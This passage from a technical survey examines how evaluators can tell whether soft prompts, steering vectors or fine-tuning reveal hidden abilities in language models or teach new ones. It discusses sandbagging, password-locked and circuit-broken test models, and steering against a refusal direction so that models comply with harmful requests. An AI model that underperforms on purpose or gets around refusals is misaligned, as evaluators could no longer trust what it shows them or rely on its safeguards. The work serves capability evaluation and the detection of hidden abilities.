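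An evaluator can sometimes test the knowledge that a skill requires. Planning a chemical synthesis, for example, takes a general procedure and many facts about particular reactions. Fitting examples might teach the procedure, but they can't teach most of the facts. If a soft prompt fitted to some reactions also improves plans that depend on unrelated ones, the facts about those unrelated reactions were probably already in the model. The planning procedure could still be new, and a learning curve is better evidence on that question.

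### Failures to transfer

An intervention can also fail on held-out questions even though the model has the ability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) built function vectors for relations such as "opposite of" from prompts in three formats: open-ended English, another language such as French, and multiple choice. The vectors often failed when the format changed, and for the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

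They then added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B while it read an open-ended English prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. For the word "salty", these were the largest increases in probability:

| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", apparently the start of "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
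| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Opiełka and colleagues built the concept vectors from attention heads that respond similarly to the relation in every format. These vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but they transferred more consistently across formats. The model could produce opposites, so an evaluator who tried only the multiple-choice function vector would have missed this ability.

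Format matters in unlearning too. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, reports that recovery is stronger when the retraining data is closer in topic to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, partly because the benchmark's larger datasets also received more training steps. With equal steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared.

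In one experiment, a model was trained to forget the full names of ten fictitious authors. Retraining it on other questions about the same authors recovered fewer of the names than retraining it on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same sentence form. After one of the unlearning runs, the questions about the same authors recovered none. Yet these questions contained the forgotten names, while the more effective ones did not. Leaked answers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery, and failing to recover the names with one sentence form is weak evidence that the model no longer knows them.

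Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, deliberately made transfer fail. They divided WMDP questions into sets A, B and C, and had a model unlearn first A, then A and B, then all three, while preserving its knowledge of the sets not yet targeted. They reasoned that each stage would create a separate mechanism for suppressing knowledge. After retraining on the multiple-choice questions in C, the model's accuracy on A was 26%, close to guessing, compared with 43% when the same retraining followed ordinary unlearning.

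When Qian and colleagues retrained the model on raw text for C instead of questions, accuracy on A rose to 36%, even though the usual reading was that the facts in A were gone. Some of the increase might be leakage, since long passages can contain answers to other questions. The rest would be knowledge that the first test missed.

When an intervention fails on a new format, the evaluator can fit a second intervention in that format, again using questions independent of the test. If the second one works, the first was probably too narrow. Fitting a single intervention to several formats at once also makes it less likely to depend on patterns specific to one format.

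## Checking whether activations stay within their normal range

An evaluator can also examine the hidden states that an intervention produces. A model's later layers learned to process the hidden states that real text causes. If an intervention creates a state that no text would cause, those layers may respond in ways they never do in ordinary use, and a gain may come from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task or for anything else.

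Interventions can easily push hidden states outside their normal range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the natural hidden states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually does this for natural states of almost any shape. They also measured three common methods on real models: adding a difference of means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which *CausalGym* also tested. With all three, the altered states differed more from natural states than two samples of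 natural states differed from each other.

### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can appear to change information that a model uses but actually work through an otherwise unused pathway. The paper studies patching along a single direction, the same intervention as in *CausalGym*.

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The coordinate $a$ is 1 if Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 if it comes second, but no later layer uses it. The coordinate $b$ is always 0 on natural text, but later layers would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of $a$ causally disconnected and the direction of $b$ dormant.

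Suppose input $A$ has the state (1, 0) and input $B$ has (−1, 0), and the patch copies from $A$ into $B$ along the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two states differ by 1.41 along $v$, so the patch adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The later layers respond to the new value of $b$, and the output changes as if the patch had reversed the order of the names. Patching along $a$ alone would not change the output, because no later layer uses $a$. Patching along $b$ alone would not change it either, because both inputs have $b = 0$. Even copying the entire hidden state from $A$ would leave the output unchanged.

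### Five checks

The evaluator runs the same inputs with and without the intervention and saves the hidden states. For a soft prompt, they compare the states at the question's tokens, because the soft prompt's vectors have no counterpart in the run without it.

1. Divide the length of the altered state by the typical length of natural states at the same layer and position. This is the norm ratio.
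2. Calculate the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the state is from the natural average, relative to how much natural states vary in each direction.
3. Find the distance to the nearest state in a large sample of natural ones.
4. Fit a model of normal activations, reconstruct the altered state with it, and measure the error. The model could be a few principal components, which are the directions in which natural states vary most, or a sparse autoencoder.
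5. Repeat these measurements at several later layers.

With $\mu$ as the mean of the natural states and $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

To see how the checks differ, suppose 1,000 natural states form two equal clusters around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The reconstruction keeps only $a$. An intervention starts from (−1, 0) and moves the state to one of four places:

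| State | Norm ratio | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest natural state | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 99% of natural states | 0.75–1.26 | up to 2.8 | up to about 0.06 | up to 0.26 |
| (0, 1), the dormant direction | 1.0 | 10.0 | about 1.1 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0 | 0 | about 0.7 | 0 |
| (2, 0), past the other cluster | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 0.7 | 0 |
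| (1, 0), in the other cluster | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.01 | 0 |

The norm ratio misses the dormant direction because the state keeps its usual length. Mahalanobis distance misses a state in the gap between the clusters because the overall average lies there. It would rank states by rarity if natural states formed a single elliptical cloud, as *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its theoretical analysis. Reconstruction error misses any shift along the directions that the reconstruction keeps. The last state passes every check, although the intervention has moved the model from one answer to the other.

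### Thresholds, and what many dimensions hide

Thresholds should come from natural inputs that resemble the test inputs. The evaluator can use half of them to calculate the mean, covariance and components, and the other half to find the threshold below which 99% of natural states fall. Using the same states for both would make the threshold too strict, because a covariance matrix fits its own sample better than new data.

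On 500 questions, about five natural states will exceed a 99% threshold by chance. Checking four measures at ten layers gives each question 40 chances for a false alarm instead of one. One remedy is to convert every measurement to a percentile, take the most extreme percentile for each question, and set a single threshold on those values.

If the model fails on nearly all the natural inputs used to define the normal range, a state that leads to a correct answer may look abnormal only because the sample contains so few such states. It helps to include questions that the frozen model gets right and prompts with worked examples.

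All the distance measures become less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical natural state has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, and 99% of natural states are below 65.6. A steering vector that shifts one coordinate by eight standard deviations, far outside that coordinate's natural range, raises the typical distance only to 64.5. The shift would have to reach almost 15 standard deviations to bring a typical state to the 99% threshold.

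Distance to the nearest natural state has the same problem. Two natural states in this example are typically 90.5 apart, and the eight-standard-deviation shift increases that only to 90.9. The norm ratio is also insensitive, since adding a vector a quarter as long as the activation and at right angles to it increases the length by just 3%. The effect is less extreme in real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer directions, but the evaluator still shouldn't rely on totals over all dimensions.

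It is better to measure the change along the steering vector itself. The evaluator calculates $v \cdot h$ for natural states and checks where the steered value falls among them. In the example, this would show a shift of eight standard deviations. Estimating the spread along one direction also takes only a few hundred states, whereas the full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries and cannot be inverted if it is estimated from fewer than 4,096 states.

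The sparse autoencoder that Grant and colleagues tested altered natural states even when it was only reconstructing them, so an evaluator can interpret a nonzero reconstruction error only by comparing it with errors on natural states. A flexible autoencoder may also reconstruct some unnatural states with low error.

Each state can look normal even when the set as a whole does not, for instance if an intervention moves the states for every question to the same plausible point. Grant and colleagues therefore also use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. They compare the result with the distance between two natural sets.

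### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small. After a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away, the model names Mary as the recipient, and earlier research had traced how it does this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions along which a patch would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. One was in a feed-forward layer that the earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing, and the other was in the residual stream.

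The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

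In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, and patching the entire activation did not help. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. After replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a patch can succeed without relying on anything the layer has learned. In the larger GPT2-XL, similar patches changed the facts the model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but patching the entire activation had a negligible effect.

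Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine pathway look like an illusion. They use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the middle value plus the last. The last value carries the signal, but part of its direction doesn't affect the output, because changes to the middle and last values can cancel out. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect.

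By the same calculation, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order on this network. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation also rescales the remaining part to full length, which they expect to make the apparent illusion larger. With these numbers, rescaling makes it smaller, and both directions keep their full effect. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so rescaling removes the difference between the two being tested.

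The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer's output has 768 dimensions, and the residual-stream direction passed the test there. Makelov and colleagues also have evidence from patching the entire activation and from random weights. Wu and colleagues' better objection is that the effect is small. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three components with an effect this large would reliably change the answer.

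Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because the patch reveals a real fact about the network's geometry. For an evaluator, the disagreement is mostly about where a model stores information. The patch entered GPT-2 through an unusual route, but the later attention heads that select a name seem to have worked as usual. The result is therefore poor evidence that the feed-forward layer represents name order, but it does not show that the patch taught the model to pick out names.

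For a fixed steering vector added just before a weight matrix, an evaluator should check how much natural activations vary along the part of the vector that the matrix uses. Removing the disconnected part, which the matrix ignores, leaves the output exactly the same because the vector's size is fixed. That part matters in a patch because it determines the size of the shift.

### Random directions and the dose-response curve

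Adding a random vector of the same length as the real one tests whether any vector of that length would raise the score. The evaluator draws each coordinate from a normal distribution, rescales the vector, and adds it at the same layer and token positions as the real one. They repeat this with at least 20 random directions. If they tuned the strength of the real vector, they also tune the strength of each random one.

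The dose-response curve shows how the score changes with the vector's strength. Bodin and colleagues measured such curves for two eight-billion-parameter models, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed each vector as the average activation on requests that are refused in the example responses minus the average on requests that are answered. Subtracting a vector should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They rescaled all the vectors to the same length and applied them at many strengths.

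Bodin and colleagues' overall score is the share of prompts on which the response flipped at some strength without degenerating into repetition. On Tülu, vectors from its own fine-tuning data scored between 92.4% and 99.0%, and a random direction scored 18.2%. On Llama, vectors from the same datasets scored between 86.7% and 96.0%, and a random direction scored 8.3%. They report only one random direction for each model, so the spread between random directions is unknown.

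These are the results for 100 harmful requests to Tülu, which complied with 3% without steering. The first vector uses data from all seven main datasets. The "letter vector" comes from an older set of contrasting answers, with activations taken at the token for the answer's letter.

| Strength | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-dataset vector, complied (%) | 10 | 38 | 79 | 91 | 62 | 26 |
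| Seven-dataset vector, degenerate (%) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 78 | 100 |
| Random direction, complied (%) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, degenerate (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Letter vector, complied (%) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter vector, degenerate (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 100 | 100 |

A response can count as both compliant and degenerate if it starts to answer and then falls into a loop. The judge checked only whether the model began to fulfil the request, not whether its answer was right. An evaluator measuring ability would need to plot correct answers instead.

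The seven-dataset vector had a large effect at strengths 4 and 6, where almost no responses degenerated. This is much better evidence than a gain that appears only when the model is close to breaking down. Evaluators should test more than one strength, because this vector looks weak at 12 and is hard to distinguish from noise at 2.

Vectors of equal length did not disturb the model equally. At strength 10, the seven-dataset vector made 78% of responses degenerate, while the random direction made none degenerate. It is fairer to compare them at strengths that do similar damage. With the random direction at strength 12, 34% of responses were degenerate and the model complied with 5% of requests, compared with 27% and 91% for the seven-dataset vector at strength 8. The letter vector at strength 8 did far more damage and produced no compliance, so disruption alone doesn't explain why the seven-dataset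 vector made the model comply.

Testing many strengths also gives the random direction more chances to flip a prompt. It flipped no more than 5% of prompts at any single strength in the table, but it flipped 11.7% of the prompts in the two sets of harmful requests at at least one of the strengths tested. Most of those prompts flipped only at strengths of 10 or more.

Random directions are an easy control to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 to any given vector, so it rarely resembles a direction that the model uses. Yuan and Vlachos's vector, for example, beat random directions but not shuffled labels. The rescaled difference between two randomly chosen natural activations is a harder control, because it at least points in a direction in which the model's activations vary.

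Bodin and colleagues also express the vector's strength in units of the distance between the average state for refused requests and the average state for answered ones. On Tülu, the median flipped request in one set of harmful prompts needed between 0.8 and 2.5 units, depending on the vector. The higher values push the average state well past the other group, like the state (2, 0) in the earlier table, so an evaluator should report the strength in these units next to the gain.

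### Unusual states and ordinary pathways

An abnormal activation is a warning, but it doesn't show that the intervention taught the model anything. Some changes have no effect because the next weight matrix maps them to zero, and Grant and colleagues regard these as harmless for most claims about behaviour. An abnormal activation can also trigger a pathway that the model routinely uses.

One example from Grant and colleagues shows both an unused and an ordinary pathway. A small network answers "A" whenever any of its three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between A and B states to two B states, which changes the network's answer to "A" for both. The change comes from unit 3, the unused pathway, in one case and from unit 1, as it does for some natural A inputs, in the other.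 Both altered states are the same distance, 0.87, from the nearest natural state, so only a check at the next layer can distinguish the two cases.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving such a state back to the nearest point between natural A states. In this example, the correction removes the effect, which they take as evidence that the abnormal state caused it. But the corrected point lies halfway between two natural A states, and the network doesn't answer "A" there either. The correction also removes the effect that came from the ordinary unit. Losing a gain after this correction is therefore weak evidence that the original pathway was abnormal.

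Unused pathways can also have delayed effects. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal to the same network, the altered state from the unit 3 case still gives "A" while the signal is weak, but switches to a third answer once the signal exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs, the switch requires a signal above 1. Researchers should therefore also test an intervention in other contexts, even if it looks safe on one set of prompts.

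An intervention can disturb activations heavily while producing gains it did not teach. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) steer parallel runs of a model apart so that their answers vary more. At every token, they calculate orthogonal steering vectors of equal length and add them to the attention output at one layer. When 20 runs start from identical states, each vector in the stronger setting is about 3.2 times as long as the activation it modifies. This ratio falls as the runs diverge, and the residual stream dilutes the vectors' effect.

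Zhu and colleagues calculate the vectors from the current activations alone, so the vectors contain no correct answers. Yet when Qwen3-1.7B wrote test cases for programs, its tests covered 91% of program lines, up from 60% with ordinary sampling. The share of test cases with valid syntax rose from 18% to 72%, which suggests that much of the gain came from format. Random orthogonal vectors of the same length would be the natural control, especially since they start their optimisation from such vectors.

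Activations within the normal range don't prove elicitation either. On a four-option question, the hidden state just before the answer depends on which letter the model is about to give. An intervention that is given the correct answer, C, can therefore move the model into a natural "C" state and pass every distance check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* rotates a hidden state towards states that lead to the right answer, which leaves even its length unchanged. Assigning random wrong answers would reveal whether an intervention is supplying the answer in this way.

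An evaluator can also fit an intervention so that its activations look normal. Grant and colleagues add a penalty during fitting that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the desired properties. On a small synthetic task, this cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. Interventions with smaller distances also worked better on a new version of the task, which is a good reason to use the penalty. But Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways can remain. The penalty also makes the distance check weaker evidence, because the intervention has already been optimised to pass it. An evaluator who uses such a penalty should keep at least one measure out of the fitting, such as which units are active at a later layer.

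## Testing the controls on models whose abilities are known

Each control gives only indirect evidence about what a model could already do, so an evaluator can run every control correctly and still misjudge a gain. To measure how often a control is wrong, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. They can train a model to hide an ability, pretrain one without the data that would teach it, or compare checkpoints from before and after a model learned it.

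### Hiding an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues say a model has a capability if it shows that capability under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt for translating French words can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

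A password guarantees that such a prompt exists. They locked models as follows:

1. Fine-tune a strong model to do the task as well as possible.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate the strong one, so that it at least attempts the task.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original strong model to give the strong answers when the password surrounds a question, and the weak answers when it doesn't.

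For programming, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model learned to imitate Pythia-1B's poor answers when the prompt lacked a password. Its score with the password shows how much ability an elicitation method could recover without the password.

One good demonstration was often enough to unlock long answers, but the quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Fine-tuning on Llama 7B's answers, which were often incorrect, raised the locked models above Llama's own accuracy but often left them far below their score with the password. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so fine-tuning can produce a small gain even when the training answers are no better than the model's own.

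Training a locked model on one task often unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, accuracy in the other areas was as high as after demonstrations from all areas. Unlocking also spread between mathematics and programming in a model locked on both, and often between subjects with different passwords. The effect varied more between MMLU subjects. Demonstrations from a subject not used for locking were not very effective at unlocking the model.

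Evaluators look for transfer of this kind in a held-out test, but Taylor and colleagues found that such a test can give both false negatives and false positives. One of their models sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks barely improved its score on those challenges, so a held-out test would have missed the hidden ability. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which was not hiding anything, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after a single programming demonstration, as much as it gained after a demonstration from that set.

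### Circuit-broken models

For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built models that resist elicitation more than password-locked models do. Their method is based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its hidden states away from those that lead to a particular kind of answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

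Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got a different ranking on Mistral versions of these two kinds of model. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
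| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained changes to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Both prompting methods beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Fine-tuning used few demonstrations, and its results varied widely between runs, so the gap may be due more to the training than to the models. On the circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model, both prompting methods scored close to chance for four options, so they may have recovered only readable answers.

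Niyigaba and colleagues also tested a white-box intervention on models prompted with a reason to answer wrongly. They looked for attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention, whose activity was less closely tied to that of related heads when the model was underperforming. They set the output of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt. On MMLU, this recovered more accuracy than the average for 20 random sets of the same size. It also recovered more than the averages for random sets matched by layer or by number of connections.

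Beating the average of the 20 random sets is a weak test, since several of them might still have done better. But models like these allow a check that ordinary models don't, because the evaluator can apply the same intervention when the model is trying to answer correctly. Accuracy in that condition fell by at most 1.25 points. If it had risen substantially, the intervention would probably have been doing more than removing the underperformance.

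### What a good test model needs

A model is useless for testing elicitation if training has removed the ability or if a few prompts are enough to recover it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to find security flaws in code but withhold those that a weaker model would miss. The trained model still named the withheld flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did. This is good evidence that the ability survived, and the evidence doesn't depend on a password or any elicitation method.

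Their results also show why evaluators need to run the same procedure on models that hide nothing. These are the percentages of hard-to-find flaws that each model reported:

| Model | Plain prompt | One worked example | Brief training on unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, hiding nothing | 7.8 | 28.1 | 9.2 |
| Original strong model, hiding nothing | 71.2 | 81.0 | 32.0 |
| Password-locked model | 0.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
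| Final model, trained to resist elicitation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

One worked example raised the weaker model's score by 20 points and the password-locked model's by 13. Anyone judging by the size of the gain would have wrongly concluded that the weaker model was the one with hidden ability.

In the last column, training on unrelated chat left the password-locked model at 31.4% and reduced the original model from 71.2% to 32.0%. The training therefore removed almost all of the hiding but also damaged the skill. Comparing the locked model's score with 71.2% would confuse these two effects, so the right ceiling for an elicitation method is the original model's score after the same procedure.

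Finke and colleagues did not test white-box methods on their final model, but they say that such methods may work. The model would be a good test for a soft prompt or a steering vector because the usual ways of eliciting the ability fail.

Training a model to hide something can also damage it in ways that affect the controls. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published models that followed hidden decision rules, using pairs of better and worse answers. The published versions scored 86% as well as the original model in ordinary conversation, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The hidden rules also tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens, which converts hidden states directly into predicted words, in the models whose general abilities improved most. A method may therefore fail on a test model only because the model is damaged.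 Wang and colleagues recommend checking each test model against the original, and averaging its weights with the original's to undo some of the damage.

### Models that never saw the data

To test whether a control can detect taught ability, researchers need models that lack the ability. A model pretrained normally on data with text about one subject removed is a better choice than a random-weight model, which lacks all other abilities too. The filtered model can still process the questions and follow the format, so an intervention can use the same general mechanisms as in an ordinary model.

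*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning aimed at restoring what the filter had removed. The best methods applied after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. One would expect recovery to be this slow if the model had to learn the subject from scratch.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtered models with models that had learned the subject and then gone through RMU, the unlearning method that mostly hides facts. When the researchers fine-tuned both on the subject, error fell almost immediately in the unlearned models and gradually in the filtered ones. Donoway and colleagues' theory predicts the first pattern for elicitation and the second for teaching.

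The size of the difference depended on the filter. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed this many times as much fine-tuning text as the unlearned ones to reach normal performance:

| Filter | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Remove whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Keep the text, but don't train the model to predict the flagged tokens | 3 times |
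| Remove the flagged tokens | 13 times |

A control based on learning speed should easily detect a 13-fold difference but would often miss a 1.5-fold one. The second difference may be smaller because document filters miss some relevant text. Filtering needs accurate labels on huge amounts of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as a critical problem. Related knowledge that passes the filter also matters, since practice on a related task in *Bits That Count* was enough to make later learning look like elicitation.

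Researchers need to check that a model trained on filtered data lacks the ability. For factual knowledge, they could fine-tune the model on some of the facts the filter was meant to remove and test it on others that can't be inferred from them, as Deeb and Roger did after unlearning. If accuracy on the test facts rises well above guessing, the filter probably missed some of this information.

A model can also be harder to teach than one whose pretraining data only left out the subject. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining, and finds that the resulting models learn the subject from fine-tuning much more slowly than models trained with filtering alone. These models are safer to release, but they are an unusually easy test for a control meant to detect teaching.

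### Before and after an ability appears

Saved copies from a single training run avoid some of these problems, because the architecture and training data stay the same. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed a small image generator through its training on large red, large blue and small red circles. They then prompted it to generate small blue circles, which were not in its training data.

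They tried three ways of asking at each saved step:

- **Ordinary prompt:** give the model the usual numbers for the size and colour.
- **Exaggerated prompt:** make the colour values more extreme than any normal request for blue.
- **Latent intervention:** add or subtract the parts of the model's internal representation that correspond to a concept, such as blue.

In five training runs, the exaggerated prompt and the latent intervention both began to produce small blue circles after about 6,000 steps. Ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. None of the three methods produced the right images before about 6,000 steps.

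Between these points, the model was mostly learning to connect the prompt to something it could already do. Park and colleagues took the part that processes the prompt from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier copies of the model. With this change, the model could produce small blue circles from ordinary prompts starting at about the same training step as with the other two methods.

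They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. In 2 million training steps, the model never learned to generate images of women wearing hats from ordinary prompts, but a latent intervention began to produce them at around step 500,000.

This is good evidence that a latent intervention can find an ability before prompts do. It is less useful for measuring a control's errors, because the date of the ability comes partly from the interventions themselves. The results could look much the same if the latent intervention supplied part of the skill but needed machinery that formed at around 6,000 steps. This is less likely because different methods agree and because the kind of images the model produced changed suddenly at the same point in training. Researchers could reduce the risk by using only copies of the model from well before and well after the change. The experiments also involve small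 image generators and simple concepts, so the timing may be less clear for a skill such as writing software.

### Artificial and natural hiding

In Park and colleagues' image generator, nothing suppressed the ability, but the ordinary prompt didn't elicit it. A password-locked model, by contrast, has a working route from the question to the good answer, but an added rule blocks it. An intervention that only disrupts the network could break the rule but is unlikely to build a missing route. A control tested only on locked models may therefore make more errors on abilities that are latent but not suppressed.

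Greenblatt and colleagues raise similar doubts. Their models can follow a simple rule about the password, whereas a naturally hidden ability may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the strong answers into each model, which probably made those answers easier to bring out. To test whether locking a finished model made a difference, they trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still needed little.

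Few natural cases of hidden ability are known. Greenblatt and colleagues mention language models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Finke and colleagues point to censored models, which their developers trained to withhold knowledge. Neither kind has a password that researchers could use to measure exactly how much ability is hidden.

The type of hiding can change the results a lot. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added random noise to the weights of models that were underperforming because of a prompt. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of single attempts improved the score by a larger factor than the best attempt on the same model when it was not underperforming. That best attempt therefore looks like an excellent threshold for detecting prompted underperformance. Taylor and colleagues typically saw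 scores double in models prompted to underperform, but noise had much less effect on models trained to imitate weaker ones. The best noise level multiplied those models' scores by only 1.09 on average where they were hiding ability, and by 1.04 where they weren't.

### Scoring a control

To score a control on models whose abilities are known, the evaluator fits the same kind of intervention to every model and applies the control. The evaluator then counts separately how often the control misclassifies a hidden ability as taught and how often it misclassifies an absent ability as latent.

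The cases where the model lacks the ability must include interventions that raise the score, because without a gain the control has nothing to classify as elicited or taught. Taylor and colleagues found a good example by accident. Their models played tic-tac-toe against a program that always made the same moves, so one demonstration of a win contained the entire solution. After training on it, most models won almost every game, including models that had not been hiding any ability.

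Some cases are mixed, so neither "latent" nor "taught" describes the whole gain. The model that sandbagged on hacking challenges scored 13 points higher with its password, but training on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. At most 13 of those points came from the ability it was hiding. The rest could be taught ability or ability that the password didn't bring out. An evaluator should score such cases by how well the control estimates the hidden part.

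In this invented example, an evaluator has 40 models with a hidden ability and 40 without it. They call an ability latent if the net gain reaches a threshold:

| Threshold, in points | Hidden abilities called taught | Absent abilities called latent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| 5 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| 10 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| 15 | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

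The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how common hidden abilities are. If a share $p$ of the tested models have the ability, the expected cost per model is

$$p\,c_{\text{miss}}\,r_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}\,r_{\text{false}}$$

Here $r_{\text{miss}}$ and $r_{\text{false}}$ are the error rates in the table's last two columns, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the weights given to each error. Suppose missing a hidden ability is five times as bad as wrongly calling an absent one latent. If half of all models have the ability, the best of the four thresholds is 2 points. If only one in ten has it, the best is 10 points, because models without the ability produce most of the errors.

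If 100 of 1,000 models had the ability, the control would correctly flag 65 of them as "latent", but it would also flag about 68 of the other 900, so about half of its "latent" verdicts would be wrong. A threshold that works well on an even mix of test models can therefore give poor evidence about a typical model.

These rates also have wide margins of error. With 3 errors in 40 models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Forty variants of one base model provide less information than 40 unrelated models, because they are likely to fail in the same way. The evaluator should choose the threshold on some model families, measure the errors on others, and report the rates separately for each way of hiding an ability. If a verdict depends on several controls, the evaluator also has to measure the combined rule's errors, because controls that share a weakness will often be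 wrong together.

No published study appears to have scored the full set of controls in this way. Taylor and colleagues came closest to measuring such errors for elicitation methods, but they say their ten models, across two games, are too few to estimate detection rates. Six of the ten had no hidden abilities, and even a control that made no mistakes on those six could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

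## One steering result and one soft prompt taken through all the controls

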